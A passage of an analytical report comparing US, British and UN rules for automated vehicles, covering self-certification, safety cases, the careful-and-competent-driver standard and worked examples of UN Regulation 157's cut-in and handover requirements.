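States would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, insurance rules and management of congestion, and injured people could still sue under common law. It is less clear whether a state could keep a permit that depends on how well a car drives, such as California's. The bill's prohibition mentions making and selling vehicles, so a state might still refuse to let one operate. But the substitute expressly preserves state authority over operation only where it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or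 performance" of the driving system. Lawyers for a robotaxi company would presumably argue that this bars permits based on performance.

### A truck bill with a human benchmark

The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) is a five-year, $580 billion transport package that includes rules for driverless trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, report that the House transportation committee advanced it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Despite the paper's title, the full House had not voted. The bill's driverless provisions cover commercial vehicles, such as those weighing at least 10,001 pounds, and exclude most robotaxis.

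The Department of Transportation would have two years to issue the safety standard, and each maker would certify that its safety case meets that standard. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the maker has to support the conclusion that the vehicle will provide "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human-driven one. The SELF DRIVE Act has no such benchmark.

The benchmark is easy to understand, but it is hard to prove that a truck meets it. Suppose that human-driven trucks had one fatal crash in every 60 million miles. By the rule of thumb used earlier for school buses, a maker would need 180 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its trucks were no worse. A thousand trucks driving 100,000 miles a year each would take almost two years to drive that far. The bill, as quoted in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress*, also requires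 the maker to update the safety case before "any significant material changes" to the system. After each such change, the maker would have to justify counting the miles driven before it. In practice, it would rely on simulation and on less serious but more frequent events, and it would choose which ones to use.

Both bills prescribe the headings of the safety case and let the maker fill them in, but they differ in who might later tighten the requirements for its contents. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, the Secretary can do so alone, by regulation. The truck bill sets up an 18-member committee with seats for industry, labour, insurers and safety specialists. Peters and colleagues say its tasks include recommending standards for evaluating a long list of competencies. The committee gives truck drivers and insurers a formal part in deciding what counts as good evidence, but it can only make recommendations,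 and the department would still have to write the rules.

The truck bill is more definite in other respects. The maker of a Level 4 or 5 truck would normally take on the duties of a human driver in real-time operation, which, according to Sidley, makes the manufacturer the driver for liability purposes. The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act had a bracketed sentence treating the automated system as the driver, but both later versions omit it. The truck bill also requires a human on board any automated vehicle that carries hazardous materials or mainly carries children. This requirement limits how the vehicle is used, and a police officer can check compliance by looking in the cab.

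The truck bill would leave more state law in place. It relies on the department's existing power to set aside a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one, if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The department has to make that finding in a proceeding about the particular rule, and it has seldom done so. Writing a safety case would not automatically protect a manufacturer from state rules.

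### The argument over self-certification

Truck drivers object mainly that the companies would certify themselves. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association called the truck bill's reliance on self-certification "very troubling", according to Trucking Dive. A trucker named Wood, who spent more than twenty years in aviation, made the same complaint to Overdrive and pointed out that commercial aircraft still need two pilots after decades of automation. Unions have also resisted the SELF DRIVE Act.

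Carmakers already certify their own vehicles, but against tests that NHTSA can repeat. A carmaker that certifies a safety case is certifying its own argument that the vehicle is safe. Sidley notes that this approach may raise questions about how regulators would judge whether a safety case is adequate.

Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, gives the best reason for accepting this. In Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026), he says "there isn't agreement yet on what an appropriate performance standard is," or on how to test it. NHTSA's trouble turning its 2016 list into a standard supports him. But his argument is about whether to have a fixed test, and it doesn't show that the maker should be the only one to assess the safety case before sale. Congress could require an outside assessor without agreeing on a single pass mark.

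Bilirakis's case for the SELF DRIVE Act is that automated vehicles will save lives by reducing human error, which he blames for most crashes. But machines can also make errors, and the safety case has to establish how often they do. The industry also argues for uniformity. Ariel Wolf, general counsel of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told Trucking Dive that one set of rules would make the market more predictable and could speed up investment. That is probably true and is a reason for some kind of federal rule, but it has little bearing on how strict the rule should be.

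Cities are concerned more narrowly with cars that obstruct emergency crews. The SELF DRIVE Act's list of competencies mentions emergency personnel but does not require cars to get out of their way.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill looks likely to pass this year. In mid-June, Peters and colleagues reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act. The committee had already passed a separate motor vehicle bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles. Its leaders still hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the final transport package, so the bill's prospects depended on the same timetable as the truck provisions.

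That timetable slipped, and Congress extended the existing transport law's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the BUILD America 250 Act, and thought a vote unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days then left.

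Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress convenes in January, and its supporters have to introduce it again. The truck provisions are easier to revive. Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to chair the transportation committee, wants to start from the text of the 2026 package, which he negotiated with the committee's Republican chair. Davis, who writes for the campaign group Transportation for America, would rather he dropped that text because of how it spends the highway money.

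## Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: the safety level in statute, the behaviours in a statement of principles

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a level of safety, that of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves most of the behaviours to a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers write and Parliament approves. Below the Statement, two government agencies have developed a framework for assessing how a vehicle drives. This approach is roughly the reverse of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would list behaviours in statute and let the maker decide how reliably a car must perform them.

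The scheme is not yet running. In December 2025 the transport minister Simon Lightwood said full implementation was on track for the second half of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025).

### The self-driving test

A vehicle needs authorisation from the Secretary of State for Transport before anyone can use it as an automated vehicle. To authorise it, the Secretary of State must conclude that it "satisfies the self-driving test", which means it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in at least some places and circumstances. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road or the vehicle in order to intervene immediately. It travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

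The definition of "legally" allows for occasional errors but sets no rate. Enforcement can be stricter, because the Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation without the company's consent after a single traffic infraction, and may suspend it temporarily during an enquiry into a suspected one. NHTSA, by contrast, had to investigate Waymo's school-bus violations as a possible defect.

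The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard", which is close to circular. Section 2 makes the standard more specific by requiring principles "framed with a view to securing" two results. One is that the safety of authorised vehicles is "equivalent to, or higher than" what careful and competent people achieve at the wheel. The other is that using these vehicles makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

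Those words bind the minister who drafts the Statement, but they do not directly require any particular car to reach the level. When assessing a car, the Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the Statement, which is weaker than a duty to follow it. The Secretary of State could therefore probably authorise a car that fell a little short on one principle, after giving that principle proper weight.

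The Act does go into detail on one behaviour, the handover from the system to a person in the driving seat. Where a vehicle must be able to demand a handover, ministers must set requirements aimed at ensuring that users, including disabled users, can perceive the demand and have enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to deal with the situation if nobody takes over. Parliament set no minimum response time in seconds. The government had earlier proposed at least ten seconds, and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick told the inquiry behind the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* (2023) that suggestions ranged from two to 40.

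### Parliament's part

The first Statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament vote for it, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until then. They must also consult groups representing the industry, road users and road safety. Later changes are easier because, under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a revised Statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it. Ministers must still consult again and keep to the same two aims.

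The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) explains that statutory guidance can change with technology or public opinion. Correcting a drafting mistake in the Statement would take weeks, while correcting one in the SELF DRIVE Act's list would need another act of Congress.

The safety level is harder to change because it is in the Act. The minister responsible in 2023 told the Transport Committee that he wanted it in primary legislation but worried that this would make it harder to raise later. The words "or higher than" largely resolve that problem, since the government can aim for a higher level in a future Statement without a new Act, but not a lower one. Brian Wong, a lawyer at Burges Salmon quoted in Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026*, lists the wording among the main changes made to the Bill after its introduction.

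*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) announced the draft Statement on 17 June, and the consultation closed on 9 September. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) still referred to a draft on 27 November, and by early December the government had published neither a final Statement nor its response to the consultation.

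### Ten principles

The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains ten principles, each with a sentence or two of explanation.

| Draft principle | What it adds to "careful and competent" |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Brings in the Code's advice as well as the law, and mentions roadworks and diversions |
| 2. Maintain control at all times | Smooth and stable driving, "including during unexpected events" |
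| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards "proactively" | Anticipation: braking hard once a child has stepped out may not be enough |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | "Safe margins" that change with the conditions |
| 5. Behave predictably | A manoeuvre that is safe but baffles other drivers counts against the car |
| 6. Improve road safety "for all" | A limit on moving risk from one group of road users to another |
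| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Being "considerate" around those most at risk, such as cyclists and children |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Detecting and responding to instructions from crews and other officials |
| 9. Operate only within design limits | Recognising those limits and having a strategy for approaching them |
| 10. Take account of the territory | Comparisons with human drivers must use data relevant to Britain |

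The department drew most of the principles from the answers people gave when it asked them to describe good driving. None of the principles contains a speed, distance or failure rate, so they are little more precise as a test than NHTSA's 2016 list. Britain can use looser wording because an authority judges the vehicle before use.

Principle 8 improves on the SELF DRIVE Act's "respond to" by requiring the interaction to be safe. But its explanation covers only instructions, and an ambulance stuck behind a car does not give any. In that case, an examiner would have to rely on the principle's general wording or on the Highway Code, which advises drivers to let emergency vehicles pass.

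Principle 6 describes a result that no examiner can observe in one car. It matters because an overall improvement can hide greater harm to one group. Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists die each year, and automated vehicles change those figures to 40 and 30. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, but cycling deaths rise by half. The consultation paper argues that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group, but the draft is weaker because it asks only that any increase in risk not be "disproportionate".

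The department left cyber resilience and explainability (how far people can understand the reasons for a system's decisions) out of the draft, and prefers to deal with both elsewhere. For cyber security it points to a separate call for evidence on the wider regulatory framework, but it doesn't say where it will deal with explainability. Authorisation conditions can cover software updates and sharing lessons from incidents, and operator licensing will cover problems during journeys with nobody in charge on board. Salisbury reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft also sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these vehicles.

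Much of the practical detail will come from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency. They have adapted the assessment framework for driving examiners into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, though the consultation paper does not list them. Officials intend to use this competency framework first on applications for commercial pilots, and expect it to support authorisation later. The detailed competencies may therefore be in use before Parliament has approved the Statement.

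### Who counts as careful and competent

The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, considered three candidate standards in the review that led to the Act:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions concluded that the choice was essentially political and belonged to ministers.

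Ministers chose the competent and careful driver as the standard and asked for views in 2022. Of the 66 responses that officials could classify, 56% supported the choice, 39% opposed it and 5% were neutral. Among organisations, 73% supported it, which implies that only about a third of individuals did. No opponent thought the standard too strict. The respondents were few and chose to take part, so the split is poor evidence of public opinion.

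According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the department later commissioned six public workshops, run by DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the level of average driving. They often found its wording ambiguous. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

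The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems. It would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. That is well above the level of a newly qualified driver, and it refers to an existing selection process, for which the British draft has no equivalent.

The Transport Committee called the British standard "too weak and too vague" in September 2023. Khastgir had told the committee that engineers would struggle to implement such an abstract concept. When asked what the phrase meant, Claire Wren, a department official, said such a driver would not speed, jump a red light or crowd a cyclist when overtaking.

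That November, the government rejected the criticism. In a reply quoted in Highways News' *Government rejects claims driverless safety rules are "too weak and too vague"*, it said that a competent and careful driver is safer than the average one, and that a higher standard could delay safety improvements. It promised "detailed, clear and verifiable technical requirements" to deal with the vagueness. Nick Reed, a driverless safety specialist, said that showing a car had met the standard would be challenging, and that the public might still find some kinds of crash unacceptable.

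The safety standard is ambiguous as well as short on detail. British law already judges careless driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver, one incident at a time. A single lapse falls below that standard, so the imagined driver has no error rate. But a "level of safety" suggests a crash record, and real careful drivers sometimes crash. The Act could therefore require an automated car to be close to faultless, or allow it to crash as often as sober, attentive people do.

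The draft doesn't settle which reading applies. Wren's examples and most of the ten principles fit the first, but Principle 10 fits the second because it calls for human data "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This is the closest the draft comes to defining the careful and competent driver, and it would stop a company from making its car look better by comparing it with drunk or distracted drivers.

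The complaint that the standard is too low also has some merit. PACTS (2024), a road safety council that had earlier wanted a more demanding target, said that the Act's wording "sets a high bar". The words "or higher" allow a stricter standard, but the draft of June 2026 sets the level at "equivalent", partly for consistency with planned UN vehicle rules that use the same benchmark.

The department also argues that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent. This is a poor reason for preferring the lower standard, because the department admits in the same consultation paper that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. Its better argument is that a higher standard that keeps automated cars off the road for several years will lead to more deaths, if cars at the lower standard are safer than the traffic they replace. The number of extra deaths depends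 on how much safer a careful driver is than an average one. The government's usual statistic, that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020, doesn't measure this difference, because careful drivers also make errors.

### Behaviours or a number

A respondent to the department's 2025 call for evidence and a workshop participant each suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined for three reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results. Benchmarks are unreliable because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble with their collision data. Crash figures are available only after a vehicle has been on the road, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise it.

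Pilot fleets drive too few miles to show from death rates alone that their cars are as safe as the average driver. The transport academic David Metz told the Transport Committee that Britain has one death per 140 million miles driven. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a company would need 420 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than the average driver. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 84 years to drive that far. *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that three companies were testing robotaxis in London in October 2026, and that the one that had begun carrying passengers still had safety drivers on board.

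Counting serious injuries instead of deaths gives a result much sooner. Serious injuries were about 16 times as common as deaths in 2022, so the same calculation needs roughly 26 million miles, which 1,000 cars would cover in about six months. The department's paper cites a Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. The objection about miles therefore weakens as fleets grow, but the objection about timing still holds for a new system that has not yet driven any miles.

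techUK, the technology industry's trade body, makes a broader objection. It argues that no single metric will work for every vehicle in every operating environment, and that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will mean little until automated vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones. That counts against one national figure. It counts less against separate figures for, say, motorways and city streets.

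The argument for a numerical safety standard is that watching a vehicle's behaviour reveals little about its reliability. A short driving test works for people because examiners know roughly how human skill carries over from one junction to the next. Software can handle a hundred junctions well and fail at one that looks the same to a person. The department reasons that if each vehicle shows careful and competent behaviours, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. It offers no evidence for this inference, and Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how the inference can fail.

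Ministers will also eventually have to compare crash rates. The Act requires them to report each year on how authorised vehicles are performing, including against the Statement, and the draft commits them to assessing both of the Act's aims. They need crash rates to judge whether the roads are safer than they would otherwise have been, though patchy police data will hamper that comparison as much as it would a target. A revised Statement could later add a numerical safety standard for fleets already on the road and leave authorisation to the behavioural test. Without such a standard, a minister can judge a single collision against the ten principles but has no agreed point at which a poor year's record becomes a reason to withdraw an authorisation.

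## The UN vehicle rules: from numerical limits to a safety case

Britain chose its level of safety partly to match planned UN rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva. In June 2020 the forum adopted a regulation that set numerical limits for one automated motorway-driving feature. Six years later it adopted rules for automated driving in general, built around a safety case.

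The forum works under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 Agreement, among them Japan, the United Kingdom and most of Europe, recognise one another's type approvals. Under the 1998 Agreement, which the United States has joined, countries develop global technical regulations that each can adapt to its own system, including one based on self-certification.

### Lane keeping by numbers

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. These are Level 3 systems, so someone in the driver's seat has to take over on request. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

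The original text applied only up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The page also records that Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation had taken effect. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the amended text in force since 4 January 2023, includes the higher limit but requires that, above 60 km/h, the system be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place if the driver doesn't respond.

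Some of the firm limits still end at 60 km/h:

| Situation | Up to 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car in the same lane | A minimum gap that grows with speed, from 2 metres at 7.2 km/h to 26.7 metres at 60 km/h | National traffic rules set the gap |
| Pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h | The system must avoid a collision | The system must "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision" |
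| Stationary vehicle or blocked lane ahead | The system must stop in time | The same |
| Slower car cutting in | The system must avoid a collision if the cut-in satisfies a formula | The same formula |

The firm duty applies at 60 km/h but not at 130, although a pedestrian on a motorway is in more danger at the higher speed. Presumably the drafters doubted that cars could meet the duty at that speed.

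The handover rules apply at every speed. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does nothing, the system stops the car, but it must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins to do so, unless there is a severe failure. It should then brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate. If the point where the system can't continue is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough to allow for both the wait and the stop. A car that held 130 km/h until it began to brake would have to alert the driver more than half a kilometre ahead.

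### One cut-in, worked through

A cut-in happens when another car moves into the lane just ahead. Regulation 157 specifies which cut-ins the system must survive, using the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The relevant moment comes when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if, at that moment,

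TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Losing a speed difference of v at that rate takes a distance of v²/(2 × 6), and the delay adds 0.35 × v. Dividing both by v gives the right-hand side. The duty applies only if the intruder keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

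Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the intruder at 24 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The right-hand side is 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres. If the gap is 12 metres, the system must avoid the collision. If it is 11.5 metres, the system no longer has to do so under the formula, but it must still try to reduce the risk and may not simply switch itself off.

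An annex to the regulation contains two models of a competent and careful human driver. In the simpler one, the driver can only brake. This driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take a further 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration, about 7.6 metres per second squared.

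Suppose this driver faces the same 12-metre cut-in, and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and drifts across at 1 metre per second. Its drift becomes noticeable 0.775 seconds before its tyre reaches the reference line, so the driver starts braking 0.375 seconds after the tyre reaches the line. By then the gap is down to 8.25 metres. It shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the braking force builds up, and the driver hits the other car with a speed difference of a little over 15 km/h.

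The formula is therefore stricter than the driver model in this case. The model's driver brakes harder but takes longer to reach full braking. This is consistent with the annex, under which automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not. The driver models are guidance for situations without a formula, where the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful driver.

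Anyone with the text can repeat this calculation. Wagner, at the German Aerospace Centre, outlined the first steps for turning the requirements into a driver model in an open-source traffic simulator. That would be impossible if the pass mark were kept in a manufacturer's confidential file.

But the numerical limits cover only part of the driving. For example, Regulation 157 requires the system to respond to emergency vehicles as national traffic rules demand, and it lists an approaching emergency vehicle among the events that may require a handover to the driver. Approval has also always depended on more than the limits. A technical service, the body that carries out the approval tests, assesses the maker's safety concept as well as the car's performance on a track and on public roads.

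### Rules for any automated vehicle

The forum adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is the parallel text under the 1998 Agreement. Both cover cars, buses and lorries, and are not limited to motorways or any one feature.

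The maker must present a safety case and run a safety management system, meaning its own processes for finding and controlling risk, which must be audited. Its test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria, so simulation results count only if the maker can show that the simulator is realistic enough. Once the vehicles are in use, the maker must monitor and report on their performance, and each vehicle must store data for investigators. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

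The rules still require certain behaviour in normal, critical and failure situations, but mostly in general terms. In normal driving, the system must follow traffic law and not unreasonably disrupt other traffic. It also needs a strategy for handling instructions from "road safety agents" such as police officers, according to summaries of the drafting papers in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In critical situations, such as another vehicle suddenly cutting in, the main standard is that of a competent and careful driver.

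After a failure, the system may have to fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", formerly called a minimal risk condition. Canada has proposed adding examples of where the vehicle may come to rest, including in its lane, on the shoulder and in a parking space. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the drafters have postponed the question of a car whose stopping place contributes to a later collision. The SELF DRIVE Act's item on stable stops has a similar gap.

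General duties also depend heavily on definitions. In May 2026, Sentient Futures, an animal welfare group, proposed counting animals as "other road users". The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) record that some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Others pointed out that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The experts left the definition for a later meeting.

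The maker decides where and when the system will operate, how to show that it matches a careful driver, and which scenarios to test. It has to justify those choices to the authority.

### Why the drafters gave up most pass marks

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The main reason is probably the range of vehicles and roads. Regulation 157 needed pages of limits for one feature on one kind of road, and its driver models cover only three critical scenarios: another car cuts in, leaves the lane or brakes hard. A robotaxi in a city also encounters cyclists, school buses and double-parked vans, often at the same time.

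The drafters also wanted rules that didn't favour one design. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, helped draft the rules and welcomes them. Its *Shaping the standard* (2026) argues that rules that aren't tied to particular features let suppliers support different systems and vehicle designs. Siddartha Khastgir, who gave evidence to the Transport Committee's inquiry in Britain, also worked on the UN rules. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), he calls the safety case and learning from deployment the key features of the regulation and "a departure from traditional vehicle regulations".

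A common text also appealed to carmakers, who feared that a vehicle developed for one market could be shut out of others, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The world carmakers' association, OICA, praised the drafts for bridging the two treaties and their different certification systems. General duties are easier to fit into both systems than a long list of tests. But China's delegate said in January that her country was writing a national regulation based on the draft, with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

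### Guidance that binds nobody

The drafters have written a guidance and interpretation document for these general rules. It puts explanations and examples beside the regulatory text and adds no obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), it is meant partly to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. The drafters worked through nearly 60 requests for changes to it in the summer of 2026 and aim for adoption in March 2027.

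The guidance includes a British proposal on traffic disruption, under which a car may join a motorway from a slip road even if others have to adjust their speed. Another lists "give way" and "move out of way" as instructions that a road safety agent may issue, and lights and sirens as ways of issuing them. On that reading, an ambulance stuck behind a car is giving an instruction. This would fill the gap in Britain's draft Principle 8, but the guidance is not binding, and a maker could depart from it. The car also need not respond alone, since the maker may rely on remote staff or let a police officer drive it.

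Behavioural competencies also have a role here. The draft guidance suggests that assessors consider them, along with the operating environment, types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, when judging whether the maker's tests cover enough. According to a footnote, none of these is enough by itself. The proposed further reading includes the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice on competencies.

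The guidance is least definite on the most important question, which is what counts as a competent and careful driver. It treats this as a general concept and calls for the maker to explain how it has applied it. The maker may compare its system with a reference driver or examine the system's behaviour directly, and the guidance does not presume that either approach is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

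Regulation 157 requires every approved system to avoid a collision in the 12-metre cut-in. Under Regulation 185, one maker could use the braking model from the old annex as its reference driver. Because that modelled driver crashes in this cut-in, the maker could argue that its system needn't avoid the collision either. A second maker could hold its system to the old formula, and a third could compare its system's overall crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers. All three might gain approval, but a buyer or researcher could not tell from the approvals which car handles cut-ins best.

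Common measurements could restore some of that comparability. The European Commission has tested candidate safety indicators on US driving data that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead was best at telling crashes from normal driving, with a score of 0.883. This means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the indicator would rate the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. If every maker reported the same few indicators, authorities could compare fleets already on the road, though too late for the first approval.

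### Old handover rules, proposed again

Some of the detail lost since Regulation 157 concerned the human driver. That regulation requires the car's screens to stop showing films and other distractions as soon as the system asks the driver to take over. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, asked for a similar rule in the new texts. They also proposed stronger warnings for a driver who does not respond. Regulation 157 already requires these within four seconds, but the proposal refers to an "expected time" without giving a number of seconds.

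The same group found that the new text doesn't clearly define when a handover begins. It also worried that readers could take one clause to mean that the system must hand over whenever the user asks, even if the user isn't ready. Drafters of a general rule can reasonably leave braking strategy to engineers, but they have less reason to leave out the basic sequence of a handover, because drivers change cars and benefit from warnings that work the same way in each one.

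The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, has a related concern. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati says a car's technical ability to drive doesn't ensure that an ordinary person will know how to use it safely. He doesn't want users held responsible while the system is driving. He also calls the regulations a beginning and says operational experience will be the true test, which makes monitoring important. CLEPA agrees with much of the framework but objects to the possible cost of storing so much data.

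### How an authority judges a safety case

An approval authority, or the technical service working for it, first audits the company's safety management system. It checks, for example, that the safety policy describes who is responsible for safety and how the company involves its staff. These points are easy to verify but are little evidence of how the car drives.

The assessor then turns to the safety case. If a maker claims that its robotaxi gives way to cyclists at every junction in its service area, the assessor can ask whether the tests covered the area's junctions, weather and types of cyclist, and whether the simulator reproduces them well enough. The assessor next selects scenarios for confirmatory tests, based on the system description and the maker's claims. These scenarios can lie inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. For instance, a test in heavier rain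 than the system can handle would show whether it detects that conditions have exceeded its limit.

Some confirmatory tests may be run in simulation, using the manufacturer's own tools. This allows many more runs, but the assessor then depends on the manufacturer's software, and a few track runs can't make up for that. Confirmatory tests are better at catching a false claim than at proving a low failure rate.

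If the system is involved in a collision during the maker's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the draft guidance expects the maker to find the root cause. If the system contributed, the maker must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. That may be difficult with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing an action. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that such systems' decisions are hard to inspect and their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators may struggle to find a cause. It proposed considering special requirements for them. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through company processes, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. That would make updates quicker, but the rules would be less directly about what the car does.

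Assessors will not always be able to rely on the text of Regulation 185. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in it that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. A manufacturer could reasonably object if an assessor tested for something the rules don't require. The United Kingdom asked whether the section on assessment should be kept, changed or removed.

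Mutual recognition makes differences between authorities more serious. In January, Switzerland asked whether an authority must meet the competence requirements when it accepts another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A maker could therefore look for a lenient authority and use its approval elsewhere. The same risk exists under Regulation 157, but authorities have less room to disagree about a formula than about whether an argument is convincing.

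The forum has set up workshops where authorities exchange interpretations of the rules, with Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs. Carmakers and testing bodies supply the secretariat. They know the practical problems, but they also have a commercial interest in how strictly authorities interpret the rules.

### Fitting a safety case into self-certification

The US has no approval authority to review a safety case before a vehicle is sold, and the global technical regulation allows for this. For instance, a late amendment to one paragraph replaced the words "approval authority" with "assessment". A country can require manufacturers to write a safety case and decide for itself who checks it and when. Under US self-certification, the manufacturer would presumably judge its own case first, and NHTSA would examine it afterwards if it had a reason to.

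In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing US standards and how it would affect innovation. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents licensing officials, replied that it preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). A coalition run by the energy-security group SAFE described the issue partly as a global race to set AI standards (SAFE, 2026).

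The question about conflicts is the hardest. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single, bright-line performance metric, which is hard to reconcile with the Chrysler decision. NHTSA could probably still require a safety case to contain certain documents and figures, because anyone can check whether they are included. The SELF DRIVE Act would avoid part of the problem by requiring safety cases in statute.

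The US vote for the global technical regulation did not make it US law. According to NHTSA's notice, each country in the 1998 Agreement should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and should give the forum written reasons if it finds that it can't. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies and emergency responders. For now, the US is pursuing the safety case through guidance and the test standard through its planned competency rule.

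### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the formal notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), parties to the 1958 Agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. The guidance is due for adoption about two months after the regulation enters into force, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

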